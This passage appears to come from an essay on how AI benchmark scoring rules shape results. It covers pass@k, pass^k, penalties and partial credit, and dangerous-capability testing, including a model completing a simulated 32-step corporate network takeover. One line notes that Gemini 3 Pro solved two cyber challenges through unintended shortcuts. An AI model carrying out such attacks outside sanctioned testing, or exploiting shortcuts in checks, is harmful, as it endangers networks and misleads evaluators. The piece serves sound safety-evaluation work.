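Hariri and colleagues propose replacing pass@k with what is in practice pass@1 with a margin of error. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), go further and fit a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is. NIST tested the method on 22 models and three benchmarks, and reports that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Better intervals would settle many arguments about small leads on leaderboards, but they can't fix a badly chosen scoring rule, because a pass@100 score with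 a narrow interval still describes results for someone who can check a hundred answers.

The simplest option is pass@1 averaged over several runs, which Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI already use for many tests. It requires no choice of k, penalty or prior, and it is easy to understand as the chance that a single request succeeds. It is probably the right default for a headline score, although it doesn't measure consistency.

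An evaluator can apply most of these rules to the same set of runs. Five runs of each task are enough to calculate pass@1 with an interval, pass@5 and pass^5. Stated penalties require new runs, because telling a model the rule changes its answers.

### From claim to rule

| Claim | Rule that suits it | What to publish beside it |
|---|---|---|
| The model usually gets this right when asked once | Pass@1 over several runs | Interval and number of runs |
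| It can find a solution that a trustworthy checker will confirm | Pass@k | k and the cost per success |
| A product that makes many attempts gives the right final answer | Consensus@k or best-of-n | The selector and the cost per answer |
| It can do this work unattended | Pass^k and the full-completion rate | How bad the failures are |
| People can rely on its factual advice | A penalty set by the cost of an error | Shares of right, wrong and blank answers |
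| Models are improving at tasks they can't yet finish | Partial credit | Floor score and full-completion rate |
| It can't do serious harm | Many attempts, with credit for partial progress | Attempts, spending limits and safeguards |

Pass@k suits formal proof best, because a computer can reject the failed attempts and nobody has to read them. A thin set of software tests isn't a trustworthy enough checker for this. Even for formal proof, the cost of the attempts matters. If each attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, a proof costs $200 on average, but someone with only $200 to spend has a 64% chance of getting one, since all 20 attempts may fail.

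For unattended work, pass^k distinguishes predictable failures from random ones. Suppose two agents each handle 90% of a shop's refunds correctly, but one always fails on the same refund types while the other has a 10% chance of failing on any refund. Their pass^8 scores are 90% and 43%. The shop can send the refund types the first agent fails on to its staff and let the agent handle the rest unattended, but it can't do this with the second agent because any refund might fail.

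Even pass^k gives every failure the same weight. In its comment on NIST's draft guidance, Princeton University contrasts an agent that returns results in the wrong format with one that deletes a production database. An agent with a slightly lower pass^k may be the better choice if its mistakes are easy to undo.

For factual advice, the evaluator can sometimes estimate the penalty for a wrong answer directly. Suppose a right answer from a travel helpline saves a caller 10 minutes and a wrong one makes them miss a train and lose 90. If a right answer earns 1 point, the penalty should then be 9 points, and the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The penalty is harder to estimate for medical or legal advice, but evaluators can publish scores at several penalties and let readers decide which one fits.

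Partial credit suits claims about progress rather than completion, because an agent's average rubric score can rise from 20% to 30% without the agent completing any task.

### When one success is enough to cause harm

A developer usually benefits from a high score, but one who wants to release a model benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Strict scoring on such a test can make the model look safer than it is, because an attacker can often retry after a failure and can finish by hand what the model leaves undone.

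UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* shows how much a result depends on the scoring rule. In April 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's model ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one of ten attempts completes the attack | Yes |
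| Share of attempts that complete it | 30% |
| Average progress | 22 of 32 steps, or 69% |
| All ten attempts complete it | No |

Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, took the strict view and called this a 70% failure rate. (A pen tester is paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses.) Bowley estimated that a successful run would cost $2,900 to $3,500, including the cost of failed runs, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for a human expert who needed 14 hours. The institute puts the human time at 20 hours, which would cost $2,500 to $3,800 at Bowley's rates, so the costs were probably about even.

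That is a sensible way for a company to decide whom to hire, but a defender should read the same result differently, because an attack with a 30% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the rate, since three successes are consistent with anything from about 7% to 65%. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts in later tests.

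Partial credit gave an earlier warning than full completion would have. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, so Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that couldn't start. But Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, half of the total. NIST also uses average progress on this test, and found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The steps aren't equally hard, so a model that reaches step 17, 53% of the way through, isn't necessarily 53% as dangerous as one that finishes.

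Generous scoring can overstate the risk too. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, a failed first attempt could alert the security team and make the second much harder. Pass@k is a better fit for an attacker who can practise privately or try many separate targets than for one who gets a single chance at a well-guarded network.

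Results also depend on the token limit for each attempt. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the security company Irregular that let agents use far more tokens than usual. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens allowed models to solve about 8% of the institute's tasks for the first time. The institute warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could push it past a risk assessment threshold. An evaluator could run a hundred short attempts and still miss an ability that one long attempt would reveal. These results cover only cyber tasks, and the institute notes that extra tokens may help less with some software engineering tasks.

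#### What evaluators and developers do about it

METR (2024) deliberately favours higher scores in its guidelines. It tells evaluators to use the best-performing version of a model and to separate real failures from "spurious" ones, such as a crashed tool, a badly formatted answer or an ethical refusal. Evaluators can repair a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success, but they must never exclude runs in a way that lowers the total.

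Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, counted refusals as failures. Both choices suit their purposes. A refusal is no use to someone with a harmless question, but it is poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, because a small amount of extra training could make a stolen model stop refusing.

METR's rules are strict in some respects. METR treats a wide spread of scores on one task as a warning sign, since a lucky guess could explain the best run, and it tells developers not to train models on the test's solutions. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation that followed them.

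Developers use scores to make decisions under their safety policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. The company also uses lower alert thresholds to identify when a model may be approaching these levels.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses a lenient rule for cyberattacks, counting a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for earlier models, which put it over the alert threshold. On two of the 11, it had found an unintended shortcut. The company's experts counted these to be cautious, because they thought the model could probably have solved them properly, though the same decision would look like inflation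 on an ordinary benchmark.

Gemini 3 Pro then failed to complete any of 13 more realistic attacks, and Google DeepMind concluded that it remained below the critical level. This part of the reasoning deserves more scrutiny because it uses a strict score to reassure people. If a model fails all 10 attempts at a challenge, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. After 200 failures, the limit is about 1.5%. The number of attempts behind each zero therefore matters a lot, as does how far the model got before it failed. The company does allow a safety margin, and treats a model as potentially dangerous if it can't rule out that the model has reached the critical level.

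The same report, to its credit, uses "at least one success" for only some tasks. On multiple-choice biology and chemistry questions, where repeated guessing would eventually find every answer, the company shuffles the options and reports average accuracy. On most tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, it takes the best of 16 two-hour runs. It uses the mean on one task because the agent can't see its own scores there and so couldn't choose its best run.

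### What every published score should disclose

| Disclosure | What it lets a reader work out |
|---|---|
| k, the number of runs, and how the system chose its final answer | Whether the score is pass@1, pass@k, consensus@k or best-of-n |
| How the evaluator counted blanks, refusals and failed runs | What is in the denominator |
| Floor score | How many points require no ability |
| Full-completion rate | How much of the credit went to unfinished work |
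| Cost, and limits on tokens and time | Whether a user could afford the same result |
| Results for each task and each run | What the score would be under another rule |

The last item is the most valuable, because it makes several of the others easy to check. A benchmark with 500 tasks and five runs produces 2,500 marks, which fit in a small file. An evaluator can publish them under code numbers without revealing secret questions. If the test penalizes wrong answers, the file has to distinguish them from blanks.

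Draft guidance from NIST supports much of this list. NIST released the voluntary guidance on benchmark evaluations in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to Princeton's comment, the draft suggests that evaluators consider reporting item-level results beside averages, and describes publishing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers, who run each task five times, want stronger wording on repeated runs. They object that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

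The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose guidance builds on NIST's, is clearer about scoring rules. It says the choice between pass@k, a majority vote and the mean affects what a test measures, and that evaluators should document which one they used. It recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. It also wants evaluators to report uncertainty, keep full logs and check automatic graders against human judgements.

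UK AISI also wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, which it finds organizations don't yet do consistently. AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that a single benchmark score doesn't show how much compute the agent could use before it had to stop.

The guidance covers the floor score and the full-completion rate in less detail. The International Network recommends comparing models with a baseline, such as human performance, so that readers can tell whether 10% is a strong result. A program that does nothing would be an equally useful baseline and much cheaper to run. The Network also leaves the special problems of testing agents to other documents, although unfinished work matters most for agents.

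Disclosure doesn't help much if the reader has to compare figures from different tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged a 59% success rate on one set of cyberattack scenarios and solved 20 of 22 challenges in another set at least once. The gap between these figures could come from the scoring rule or from the difficulty of the tasks. To tell which, readers would need both scores on the same tasks.

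Evaluators should also choose the headline rule before they see the results. Otherwise they can calculate five scores correctly and promote the most flattering. The International Network considers preregistration best practice, meaning that researchers agree on their objectives and methods before collecting data. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a later NIST draft with a similar approach, which gives organizations a method for building tests around their own objectives instead of relying on generic tests.

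### Objections

When a scoring rule penalizes errors, a model can score well by refusing to answer. In the SimpleQA experiment, a program that always abstained would have beaten all four leading models when each error lost 3 or 9 points. That ranking is reasonable if an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, because giving no answers would then be better than giving the ones those models gave. But nobody would buy a model that never answers, so evaluators should publish the share of questions answered beside the score.

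Evaluators should also avoid publishing scores on a scale that gives points for never answering. They can offer the model a reward for abstaining and still publish the result on the equivalent penalty scale, where a program that never answers scores zero. Pass^k and the full-completion rate don't have this problem because they give no credit for declining to answer.

Any particular penalty for wrong answers is arbitrary, including a penalty of zero, which implies that a wrong answer does no more harm than a blank. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and blank answers lets readers apply their own penalty to the behaviour that the evaluator observed. If two models swap ranks at a penalty of half a point, for example, a reader only has to decide whether an error should lose more or less than that.

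Scores under a new rule can't be compared directly with old ones, which makes progress harder to track. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing scores under both rules for a while. If they have kept the old models' answers, they can usually rescore them without rerunning the models. This is harder when the new rule includes a penalty stated in the prompt, because the old answers were produced without that prompt, but rerunning a few old models would help link the old and new scores. The International Network recommends clear version numbers for evaluations and favors using the same scoring criteria for every model in a comparison.

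Cost is the most practical objection. With a limit of 50 million tokens, UK AISI paid about $10 per run on average, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost around $10,000. That might be a significant expense for a university group, though not for a large developer. The International Network acknowledges that what evaluators with small budgets should prioritize is still an open question.

Evaluators can often save money by stopping early. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces software that keeps testing a model where the results are uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, 2026) reports an 80% saving on a leaderboard of models that handle images and text, with an interval 2.5 points wide. Savings are smaller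 for evaluations that had planned fewer runs.

Tests that use less computing can preserve a ranking more easily than a score. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes research that cut the computing needed for the HELM benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. That is enough to choose which models to test further. A claim about how often a model succeeds also needs an accurate score, which a small test can sometimes provide. The same article cites a method that used 100 MMLU questions to estimate results on 14,000, with an error of about 2%.

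Rare successes take the most attempts to detect. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, an evaluator needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. If it succeeds once in 1,000, the evaluator needs about 3,000. UK AISI's software requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, because a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for in a test of dangerous abilities. An evaluator who can run each task only once can still publish pass@1 with an interval, but has no basis for claiming that a model is consistent or that it can't do something.
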